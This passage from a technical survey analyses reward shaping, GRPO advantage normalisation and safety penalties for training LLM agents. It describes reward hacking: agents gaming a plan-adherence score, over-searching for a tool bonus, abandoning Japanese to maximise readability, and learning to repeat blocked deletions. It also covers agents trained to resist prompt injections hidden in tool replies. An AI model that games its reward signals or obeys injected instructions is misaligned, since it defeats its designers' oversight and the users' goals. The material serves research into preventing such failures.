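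The guarantee can also fail for the algorithm that the paper proposes, which rates progress towards the current subgoal. When the agent completes a subgoal, the progress reward for that step uses the old subgoal's rating, but the next reward starts from the new subgoal's rating, so the two ratings no longer cancel. If the rating drops from 1 to 0 at the switch, the agent keeps a bonus of almost 1 for each completed subgoal, which can change the optimal policy. Using the new subgoal's rating in the first of these rewards would fix this.

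*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes process reward models as a direct application of the theorem. This is true only if the step rewards are differences between potentials. The theorem does not cover a sum of raw step scores, such as the 2.6 in the padding example.

### Why shaping cancels in GRPO

GRPO usually adds up each rollout's rewards and compares the totals within a group. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each total. The update is therefore the same whether the step ratings are perfect or random. For example, if Φ(s₀) is 0.2, task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The mean falls by 0.2, the standard deviation doesn't change, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases.

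Noise can prevent the cancellation. If the trainer asks a language model to rate the starting situation separately for each rollout, the ratings may differ slightly. Suppose all four rollouts succeed, and the starting ratings are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19. The totals are then 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and GRPO gives the last rollout an advantage of +1.73 because of a rating error. Rating the start once per group prevents this.

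Shaping can help when the trainer assigns credit to each step. For example, if the situations in a failed rollout had potentials of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, its three steps receive shaped rewards of +0.4, −0.5 and −0.1, which identifies the second step as the main mistake. GRPO with one advantage per rollout would discourage all three steps equally. If the potential Φ is the true chance of success, an action's average shaped reward equals its advantage.

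If the ratings are wrong, however, crediting each step only with its own reward passes the errors on to the policy. The theorem does not prevent this, since it concerns the total reward and not the rewards for single steps. A safer method credits each step with all the reward the agent receives from that step onwards, which in the failed rollout gives −0.2, −0.6 and −0.1. The potential then acts as a baseline of the kind described in the first section, and errors in it do not bias the average gradient. But this method adds noise, and the sound first step in this rollout still gets a negative value.

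Potential-based shaping also can't reward good planning for its own sake. It gives a rollout that had a good plan but ran out of steps the same total reward as one that gave up at once. A designer who wants the first rollout to get more has to add plan quality as a separate reward and accept that this may change which policy is best.

### A plan score that the agent can game

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, rewarded planning in this direct way. Their language models solve maths problems in three stages. The model writes a "preplan" that identifies the type of problem and its likely pitfalls, then a numbered plan, and finally the solution. The reward has four terms:

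R = R_out + 0.1 · R_adh + 0.3 · R_fmt − 0.1 · R_sty.

- R_out is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, a language model rates how close the method came, for a reward of up to 0.5.
- R_adh, the adherence score, runs from 0 to 1. A language model grades how closely the plan follows the preplan, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the prompt instructs it to ignore how good the plan is.
- R_fmt is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise.
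- R_sty penalises calculation in the preplan. A program looks for six signs of it, such as phrases like "simplifies to" or three or more equals signs, and charges one point for each sign beyond the second.

Without the style penalty, the model could write most of the solution into the preplan and copy its structure into the plan. The plan would then follow the preplan perfectly, even though the model had not analyzed the problem separately. Wang and Zhang describe this risk but do not measure how often it occurs. The penalty discourages this because a preplan with all six signs loses 0.4, while adherence adds at most 0.1. But the program checks only surface features, so a model might learn to calculate in words that the program doesn't detect.

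The low weight on adherence does not reliably limit its effect on training. When every rollout in a group solves the problem, GRPO turns even a small difference in adherence into a large advantage, as it does with small deductions for extra search steps. As more problems become easy during training, the plan score determines a growing share of the updates.

The method came first on 39 of 40 measures across four models and five sets of problems. For one model, accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 46.7% with only the outcome and format terms to 63.3% with all four terms. Replacing the preplan with one from a different problem cut the same model's accuracy on a larger set from 97.2% to 46.8%, so the preplan evidently influenced what followed. All the experiments concerned maths problems without tools, where a bad plan leads to a wrong answer but not to a harmful action such as deleting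 files.

### Over-optimisation of learned scores

Training against a learned score can eventually make behaviour worse while the score keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation in 2022 for models that write single responses. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised responses against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

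More recent work shows related problems when models act over several steps. In one variant of OpenReward, Hu and colleagues gave a bonus for appropriate tool choice even when the final judgement was wrong. The model searched excessively, both during training and afterwards. Giving the bonus only for correct judgements prevented this. With no bonus, the model avoided searching and its accuracy fell. The bonus was a simpler signal than a learned plan score, but it too rewarded an intermediate behaviour that only sometimes leads to a better result.

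Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, used language models with 12 and 14 billion parameters to rate each action of a simulated car during training. They mixed the ratings into the reward in three ways, none of them potential-based, so the ratings could change the optimal policy. In several settings, cars trained with the ratings had fewer collisions than cars trained without them, but they were slower. The language models also drove cautiously when they chose the actions themselves. On one road, one model avoided collisions in 94% of episodes, but its speed score was 0.05 out of 1, even though its instructions were to drive fast when it was safe. Longer training without any ratings also made the cars safer and slower, so the language models may not account for the whole effect.

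The judge biases in Plan-RewardBench suggest that an LLM agent trained against such judges might learn to make needless tool calls and repeat failed ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this by training agents, so the size of the effect is unknown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models. But a process reward model that scores steps leniently is easy to exploit if the trainer adds up its scores, because the agent can earn more points by taking extra steps.

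Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the learned score within bounds set by the checker, or by limiting how much the agent can gain from each of several reward models. They can also collect new labels during training, because a reward model is least reliable on behaviour that was rare in its training data, and an agent that has found a weakness in the score will produce that behaviour increasingly often.

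## What a safety constraint requires

The safety cost c records that an agent broke a rule, but not how much the violation should matter. A designer can treat violations in three ways. A penalty subtracts from the agent's reward, so breaking the rule can still increase the total if the gain is large enough. A constraint on the average limits how often violations may happen, whatever the agent gains from them. A prohibition rules them out completely. "Never delete a customer backup" is a prohibition, but training usually replaces it with a penalty or a constraint on the average, both of which allow some deletions.

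### Limits on the average, the rollout and the step

The standard model of a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next situation and the reward depend only on the current situation and action. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied controllers that minimise one cost while keeping other costs within limits. For an agent with a reward and one safety cost, the problem is

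maximise E[ R(τ) ] subject to E[ C(τ) ] ≤ d,

where C(τ) is the total safety cost of rollout τ and d is the violation limit. In the disk example, C is simply c. If d is 0.01, a policy that deletes backups in 10,000 of a million rollouts satisfies the constraint.

The average covers the whole mix of tasks. If only one task in ten gives the agent access to backups, an overall limit of 1% allows deletions in 10% of those tasks. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example where the best policy depends on how many rollouts start in each of two situations. Adding harmless tasks can therefore allow riskier behaviour in other tasks, unless the designer sets a separate limit for each kind of task.

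When violating a constraint increases reward, the best policy under a limit uses the whole allowance. Suppose a cautious method frees the disk in 60% of rollouts and never harms a backup, while a reckless method always frees the disk and always deletes the backups. If at most 1% of rollouts may harm a backup, the best policy uses the reckless method in 1% of rollouts and the cautious method in the rest, and succeeds in 60.4%. Such random mixing is typical of constrained problems, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that little of it is needed. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. Szepesvári points out that random choices can be hard to justify to the people they affect.

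A limit on each rollout applies to C(τ) itself rather than to its average. For example, an agent may restart a service at most twice in one task, however rarely it does so in others. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that such limits preserve Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that an optimal policy remains optimal from every situation it reaches. The paper also shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that breaks this principle.

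A limit on each step is stricter than a limit on the total, because a single bad action violates it even when the total is acceptable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write the per-step limit as h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, where h is positive when the state sₜ is unsafe. They developed their method for control tasks, but the distinction between per-step and total limits applies equally to a list of shell commands.

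Policies with the same average harm can also distribute it differently. Suppose one policy deletes a single backup in 1% of rollouts, and another deletes 100 backups in one rollout out of 10,000. Both average 0.01 deletions per rollout. The second policy does better under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation. The first can do better under conditional value at risk, the average harm in the worst cases, because it averages 1 deletion over the worst 0.01% of rollouts while the second averages 100.

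If costs can't be negative and the limit is zero, these distinctions disappear, because the average can only be zero if violations have probability zero. But testing can't confirm that a policy meets such a limit. A policy that deletes backups in 1% of rollouts has about a 5% chance of producing no deletions in 300 test rollouts.

### The risk that a penalty accepts

A large penalty, which designers sometimes call "hard", works almost like a prohibition when the violation is certain. With a reward of v − λc and λ = 10, a rollout that frees the disk by deleting backups earns −9, while one that does nothing earns 0. If the penalty is larger than the greatest possible gain, every violating rollout scores below every clean one.

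In practice, an agent often doesn't know whether an action will break a rule. It might delete a folder without inspecting it, with a probability p that the folder holds backups. If the deletion always frees enough space, this gamble earns an average of 1 − pλ, compared with 0 for declining. With λ = 10, training rewards the agent for accepting any risk below 10%. More generally, a gamble that gains g over the best safe option pays whenever

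p < g / λ.

If a safe method already succeeds in 60% of rollouts, the gain from gambling is 0.4 and the threshold falls to 4%. Raising λ lowers the threshold further, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. At λ = 1,000, the threshold for a gain of 1 is 0.1%, and a million gambles just below that risk would still cause almost 1,000 deletions.

These thresholds assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO does not do this when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which weakens large penalties. Suppose one of four rollouts gambles and the other three decline. If the gamble succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and it gets an advantage of +1.73. If it goes wrong, the rewards are −9, 0, 0 and 0, and it gets −1.73. The advantages are equal in size, so in such groups the average update favours gambling whenever the risk is below 50%, even with λ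 = 1,000. If two rollouts gamble, the threshold for λ = 10 is about 38%.

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixes this. The lone gamble then gets +0.75 when it succeeds and −6.75 when it goes wrong, which average to zero when the risk is exactly 10%.

### Blocking an action

A designer can also prevent an action instead of penalizing it. A program between the agent and the shell could block every deletion in the backup directory and return an error message. Researchers call this shielding when a verified model of the environment determines which actions are unsafe, and masking when a simpler filter removes or replaces them.

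A block prevents a forbidden action from the first rollout, however much the agent would gain from it. A penalty changes the policy only after the agent has broken the rule during training, and the policy still assigns the action some probability. But a block stops only the actions that its check recognises, and it does not determine what the policy learns from a blocked attempt.

Suppose an agent tries to delete the backups, receives the error message, and then frees the space by clearing old logs. No backup is missing, so v is 1 and c is 0. If one other rollout in the group of four succeeds cleanly and two fail, the agent's whole rollout gets an advantage of +1, including the tokens of the refused command. Training therefore makes the attempt more likely, and the same agent could delete the backups on a server without the filter. The designer can avoid this by assigning a safety cost to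 the attempt as well as blocking it.

When a filter silently replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the trainer may credit the safe action's result to the unsafe action, which can make the policy more likely to choose the unsafe action again. The training record therefore has to distinguish the action the policy chose from the one that was executed.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared blocking with penalties for a simulated robot that moves between coloured zones. With the two blocking methods, shielding and masking, the robot hit walls at rates of 12.0% and 6.0%. The rate was 3.7% with ordinary PPO, which had no safety method, and 4.3% and 4.7% with two versions of the paper's penalty method. Three training runs per method on one robot task are weak evidence about LLM agents, but these results don't support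 the assumption that a blocked policy learns to behave more safely, or the paper's claim that its method consistently reduces violations.

### Recording a violation

A penalty or a limit needs a record of what the agent did. For LLM agents, the record can come from rules applied to tool calls, a comparison of the environment before and after the rollout, or a judge model that reads the rollout.

A rule over tool calls might assign a cost to any delete command that names the backup directory. Some rules also depend on the order of events, such as "issue no refund until the customer has confirmed". Zhang, Yu and colleagues express such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software turns each rule into an automaton, a small program whose state changes with every event. The automaton outputs a cost when the agent breaks the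 rule, with larger costs for more serious rules. They tested this on simulated robots and cars, but a log of tool calls is also a sequence of events, so the approach should transfer.

Such rules can only check what appears in the call. If the agent runs a script called "cleanup" that deletes backups, a rule that looks for delete commands misses the violation. The same rule raises a false alarm if the agent deletes an empty test folder called "backup".

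Comparing states detects missing backups regardless of which command removed them. Like the end-state checks for task success, it misses actions that don't change the data, such as reading a private file or sending it to an outsider. It can also wrongly attribute another program's changes to the agent, for instance when a scheduled clean-up runs at the same time.

A judge model can apply rules that are hard to formalise, such as a ban on misleading customers, but its errors are less predictable. In the Plan-RewardBench tests described above, judges tended to miss a safety violation that followed a series of helpful turns. A judge may also treat the agent's own account of what it did as accurate.

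When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the detector rarely flags clean rollouts. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of a million rollouts, and a detector catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of clean rollouts. It records 9,000 real violations and 49,500 false ones, so about 85% of the recorded violations are false. The measured rate is 5.85%, and it would still be 5% if the agent stopped breaking the rule. Training towards a measured limit of 1% would push the agent to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms, which may include legitimate work. Training can also reward missed violations as clean successes.

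### What a single reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If this were always true, a designer could replace any safety constraint with a suitable reward. Several papers have worked out the conditions under which it is true.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can express some tasks. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. A similar case arises in the disk example if there are two copies of a backup and the agent must delete exactly one. The agent decides on each copy in turn, and each reward depends only on the copy and whether the agent keeps or deletes it. Keeping only the first copy and keeping only the second together earn the same four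 rewards as keeping both and deleting both, so the two acceptable plans can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

The proof covers finite environments with deterministic policies and rewards, and addresses only whether a suitable reward exists, not whether an agent could learn from it. For any such task and environment, an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

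This problem disappears if the reward depends on more of the history, including whether the agent has already deleted the other copy. An LLM agent's situation already includes all the text so far, and the scoring program usually receives the completed rollout. Such results are therefore less of an obstacle for LLM agents than for a robot whose reward depends only on its current position.

A limit on the average poses a deeper problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a preference between uncertain outcomes can be expressed as a Markov reward exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Completeness requires that any two options can be compared, and transitivity forbids cycles. Independence and continuity govern mixtures of outcomes. The fifth axiom governs how preferences change when an extra step comes first, which allows the score of a whole history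 to be divided into rewards for single steps. Scoring complete rollouts removes the need for the fifth axiom but not the other four.

Independence requires that if A is better than B, mixing both with a third option C in the same proportion leaves A ahead. A limit on the average violation rate breaks this requirement. Suppose the limit is 1%, policy A succeeds in 60% of rollouts without violations, and policy B always succeeds but commits violations in 2% of rollouts. The designer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose C is doing nothing, and each policy is replaced by C in half of its rollouts. B then succeeds in 50% of rollouts and commits violations in 1%, which is within the limit, while A succeeds in only 30%. The designer now prefers B, and no single reward can reproduce this reversal.

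A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the limit is flawed. The idle rollouts did not make B safer, so a designer who cares about each customer should not rank B higher just because they diluted its violation rate. This is a good argument for setting limits on each kind of task, but it is weaker for an operator whose contract or licence sets an overall violation rate, because that operator does care about the overall rate.

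Continuity is the axiom that a strict prohibition violates. If safe success is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than a deletion, continuity requires some gamble between success and deletion to be exactly as good as doing nothing. With λ = 10, that gamble has a 10% risk of deletion. Under a strict prohibition, no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of deletion would be worse than doing nothing. Taken literally, the prohibition would also stop an agent from doing almost anything on a live server. Most designers who say "never" presumably mean that they will tolerate very little risk, which a large penalty can express if the training algorithm preserves its size.

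Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce an objective built from several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore can't reproduce the objective of maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, unless every policy or none exceeds the threshold, or both rewards rank all policies the same way. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* likewise finds that rewards that stay fixed over time can't express a broader class of goals that includes constrained problems.

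Skalse and Abate's result depends on a strict definition of a task as a ranking of all policies, with the situations, actions and discount held fixed. If the task is only to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. They prefer the stricter definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

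The looser definition doesn't help with the policy that is reckless in 1% of rollouts, because that policy randomises. Under a fixed penalty, the reckless method earns 1 − λ and the cautious one 0.6, so the best policy is always reckless if λ is below 0.4 and never reckless if λ is above it. At exactly 0.4, every mixture earns the same, so maximising reward doesn't select the one that meets the limit. This is why Szepesvári warns that even the ideal multiplier doesn't recover the constrained solution. The practical loss is small here, since setting λ above 0.4 prevents all deletions and lowers the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. An algorithm can also approach the limit by adjusting λ during training, so a goal that no fixed reward expresses may still be learnable.

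Rules about what remains possible, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, are also hard to express as rewards. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", and a server administrator might similarly require that every change can be undone. An ordinary reward can express such a rule in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in every environment unless the rule doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, deleting a folder is reversible only if the server keeps snapshots, so a fixed list of forbidden commands would be too strict for servers with snapshots or too lenient for those without. The safety cost for this rule therefore has to come from a check on each server, such as whether a second copy exists when the folder is deleted.

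## Adding the signals with fixed weights

The simplest way to merge the three scores is to multiply each by a constant and add the results. For the disk example, a designer might choose

R = v + 0.5q − λc,

so that a perfect plan is worth half as much as freeing the disk and a violation costs λ. The formula is easy to write down, but the constants don't behave as their sizes suggest, because GRPO rescales the total before the policy learns from it.

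### How large the penalty must be

Before any penalty, the four rollouts earn 1.45, 1.25, 0.40 and 0.05. Only rollout 1 deleted backups, so the penalty lowers its reward to 1.45 − λ and the group mean by a quarter of λ. At λ = 0.5, rollout 1 still earns 0.95 against a group mean of 0.66, and training makes the deletion more likely. As λ grows, the reward for rollout 1 passes four thresholds:

- Above 0.20, it earns less than the safe success (rollout 2).
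- Above 0.88, it falls below the group mean, so training starts to discourage it.
- Above 1.05, it earns less than the good plan that ran out of steps (rollout 3).
- Above 1.40, it earns less than giving up (rollout 4).

The table shows the GRPO advantages at five penalty weights.

| λ | 1: deleted backups | 2: safe success | 3: ran out of steps | 4: gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.14 | +0.80 | −0.67 | −1.27 |
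| 0.5 | +0.62 | +1.26 | −0.56 | −1.31 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +1.62 | −0.31 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −1.29 | +1.48 | +0.17 | −0.36 |
| 10 | −1.72 | +0.75 | +0.53 | +0.44 |

With a very large penalty, such as λ = 10, one violation lowers the group mean so much that giving up gets a positive advantage. The rewards for succeeding safely and giving up are always 1.20 apart, but the group's standard deviation rises from 0.58 at λ = 0 to 3.97 at λ = 10, so the gap between their advantages falls from 2.07 to 0.30. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would keep the gap at 1.20, but the reward for giving up would still be 1.76 above the group mean.

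In this group, the reward for giving up exceeds the mean once λ is above 2.95. A designer who wants to rank the deletion last and still discourage giving up therefore needs a λ between 1.40 and 2.95. With a λ in that range, an agent can still benefit from taking large risks. Gambling on a folder it hasn't inspected gains it up to 1.40 over giving up, so at λ = 2 the gamble yields more reward on average whenever the risk of deleting backups is below 70%. Lowering that threshold to 1% requires λ = 140, at which point the advantages for safe success and giving up differ by only 0.02.

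These side effects last only while violations keep appearing. In a group without a violation, λ has no effect, and giving up gets a negative advantage again if other rollouts do better. The danger is greatest early in training, when violations are common and the agent has rarely found a safe solution.

### Effective weights

The influence of each score on the advantage can be calculated exactly. Suppose the reward is a sum of scores rₖ with weights wₖ. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of score k within the group, σ_R the standard deviation of the total, and zₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / σₖ the normalised score, which measures how many standard deviations a rollout lies above or below the group's mean. Substituting these into the GRPO formula gives

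A = Σₖ (wₖσₖ / σ_R) · zₖ.

The factor in brackets is the effective weight of score k. It equals the chosen weight times the score's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum, so a score that hardly varies within a group has little influence even if its chosen weight is large.

In the disk group, the standard deviations are 0.50 for v, 0.31 for q and 0.43 for c. At λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1.07 for task success, 0.33 for plan quality and 0.46 for the safety cost. The designer weighted task success twice as heavily as plan quality, but in this group it counts 3.2 times as much. At λ = 10, the effective weights are 0.13, 0.04 and 1.09. Effective weights can add up to more than 1 because the scores partly offset one another. For example, the agent that deleted the backups also freed the disk and had the best plan.

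Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each score and the advantage. When the scores are uncorrelated, this correlation equals the score's effective weight, so GRPO mostly optimizes the scores that vary most. They also trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more. With GRPO, a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it rephrased the English sentence in English and received a readability score of 0.99 out of 1.

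A small weight doesn't guarantee a small influence either, as with the adherence score for maths plans. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every rollout fails the task but agents can still earn a small extra reward for progress. If that reward causes most of the remaining differences between rollouts, its weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all fail to free the disk and have plan scores q of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They get the same advantages whether q is multiplied by 0.5 or by 0.005.

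The remaining differences may also be mostly noise, such as inconsistent grades from a judge model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation creates a lower bound on the error of the policy update, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. With other factors equal, the bound is 100 times as high for a group with a standard deviation of 0.05 as for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

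### Normalising each score before adding

Since differences in variance distort the weights, a trainer can normalise each score within the group first and add the results afterwards:

A = Σₖ wₖzₖ.

With separate normalisation, a weight ratio of 2 to 1 makes one score count twice as much as the other in any group where both scores vary. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this calculation with equal weights. In their translation tests, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's output after training with its output before training. The Llama model won 68.8% of these comparisons after training with separate normalisation and 35.6% after ordinary GRPO. The two other models also did better with separate normalisation.

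*GDPO*, from Nvidia, uses the same idea, but after adding the weighted scores, it also divides all the advantages in a training batch by their standard deviation so that they don't grow with the number of scores. Training occasionally failed without this step.

The paper's main argument concerns information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two rollouts, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. In one group, the rollouts earn totals of 0 and 1. In another, they earn 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, although the better rollout in the second group met two goals instead of one. With separate normalisation, the advantages are −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second, before the batch step. (The paper divides by G − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, so its own figures are ±0.71 and ±1.41.)

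Summing first also hides how a rollout earned its total. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves that GRPO always gives equal advantages to rollouts with equal totals, whatever mix of scores produced them. At λ = 1.05, for instance, the agent that deleted the backups gets the same advantage as the one that made a good plan and ran out of steps.

Separate normalisation doesn't always recover such differences. *GDPO* gives the example of three rollouts that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their separately normalised scores also sum to zero unless the weights differ, although the paper claims that its method would produce non-zero advantages.

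The researchers tested the method on the tool-calling task from *ToolRL*, where the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. If each reward took only its two extreme values, equally often, correctness would have six times the standard deviation of format, and so six times the effective weight in GRPO. The researchers trained two Qwen models five times with each method, using four rollouts per question, and evaluated them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

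| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO improved both measures, though only slightly for the larger model. GRPO without the division did much worse because the model never learned the format, possibly because the division amplifies the updates from groups in which only the format varies. Without it, these groups produce much smaller updates than groups in which correctness varies.

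In the mathematics experiments, the researchers rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training, although GDPO's losses were smaller. The length reward evidently lowered accuracy, and better normalisation only partly prevented this.

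### Separate normalisation of a safety cost

Normalising the disk scores separately, with the same weights as before, changes little, and the designer still has to find a suitable penalty weight. The deletion still gets a positive advantage until λ exceeds 0.88. It falls below the good plan that ran out of steps at λ = 0.94 and below giving up at λ = 1.42. Giving up gets a positive advantage when λ exceeds 3.05.

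The normalised cost also depends on how many rollouts in the group broke the rule. If only one of G rollouts did, its normalised cost is √(G − 1), the same formula as for the advantage of a lone success. If half of them did, each violator's normalised cost is 1. Normalisation therefore penalises a rare violation heavily, and it penalises a detector's rare false alarm just as heavily. When violations are rare, most alarms may be false, as in the earlier example of a detector that flags 5% of clean rollouts.

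Normalisation also hides how severe a violation is when only one rollout in the group commits one. Suppose c counts the deleted backups instead of recording only whether the agent deleted any. If one rollout in a group of four deletes backups and the others delete none, its normalised cost is 1.73 whether it deletes one backup or 100. A designer who wants severe violations to count for more has to keep the raw scale or divide by a constant that is the same for every group.

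When every rollout in a group violates the rule, they all have the same cost, so subtracting the group mean removes the penalty whether the signals are summed before or after that step. If all four rollouts delete the backups, training still rewards the one that frees the most space or has the best plan, so the agent may get better at deleting backups. Comparing each cost with a fixed limit or a long-run average would keep the signal, because that baseline doesn't come from the group.

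### Independent tests of GDPO

Other researchers tested GDPO in 2026, with mixed results. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) found that it raised accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2% over GRPO. Ye and colleagues also found it better than GRPO for image captions, where the scores are continuous.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four coding models with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing tests and speed. The table shows the average share of programs that passed all tests on four benchmarks.

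| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO beat GRPO by 1.6 percentage points for the largest model, but the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other for the other three models. The paper's own method had the best averages, but researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so these figures need independent confirmation.

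Two other tests point to problems that normalisation can't solve. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without using correct answers. They used one reward for agreement among a model's responses and another for the model's confidence in its own text. When they summed the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising each reward separately fixed the imbalance, but training still broke down around step 240 until they added a penalty that keeps the model's outputs varied. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, reports that four versions of GDPO failed to beat a single reward that depended on a correct answer. These are one person's experiments on a small budget, so the evidence is limited, but they compare GDPO with a stronger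 alternative than a plain sum.

Developers have also begun to use GDPO for safety. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trains a model to judge whether agents behave safely. It normalises three scores separately and gives a weight of 0.4 to the harm the model identifies and 0.3 each to the source of the risk and the way the agent failed.

### Dividing by correlations

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum but divides it by a different number than GRPO does. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so the score with the largest scale usually dominates GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on scale. All the advantages within a group change by the same factor, so their order and relative sizes stay the same as under GRPO, and only the group's influence relative to other groups changes.

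This helps with large penalties. In the disk group, the new divisor is 1.20 at every λ above zero, so the gap between safe success and giving up stays at 1.00. At λ = 10, the deletion's advantage falls to −5.69 instead of stopping near GRPO's limit of −1.73, though giving up still gets a positive advantage. The designer also has to watch the scale of the rewards again, since multiplying them all by ten multiplies the advantages by ten.

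Hu and colleagues also trained agents with a safety reward. The agents had to complete a user's task while ignoring prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in tool replies. An agent earned 1 for completing the task and another 1 if the attack failed. With these equal weights, an agent that does nothing earns 1, the same as an agent that completes the user's task and then obeys the attacker.

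On the simulated environments used for training, the plain sum worked well with GRPO. A 7B Qwen model completed 90.5% of tasks that contained no attack, up from 38.1% before training, although there were only 21 such test cases. On Agent Security Bench, a separate benchmark, the same model's success rate without an attack fell from 64.8% to 30.0%. With CorrGRPO it was 59.8%. The two other models didn't lose success there under GRPO, so the fall may be specific to one model or one training run. Still, the result shows that a policy can look safe and useful on its training tasks and lose much of its usefulness elsewhere. The paper didn't test GDPO on these agents.

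### Lowering the weight of an easy reward

If the agent neglects the main goal, developers can try lowering the weight of the competing reward. *GDPO* tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model trained to solve maths problems within a length limit. Writing a short response is much easier to learn than solving a hard problem. When a smaller model was trained with equal weights, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell.

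The researchers kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on the AIME problems shifted by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently increase the share, which clearly rose only at 0.25.

The formula for effective weights may partly explain this. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, only the length reward varies, and GRPO's division cancels its weight. GDPO keeps the weight until the batch step, but the group still has no correctness signal to oppose the length reward. The weight can settle a conflict only in groups where both rewards vary and favour different rollouts. A model can therefore learn to be brief from all the other groups, even if the designer considers brevity unimportant.

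A safety cost may behave similarly when the agent can easily stay safe by doing nothing. Halving λ won't necessarily halve the agent's caution, and small changes may have no visible effect until the agent suddenly takes more risks. *GDPO* reports more predictable results from rewarding brevity only in correct answers, which is a form of gate.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

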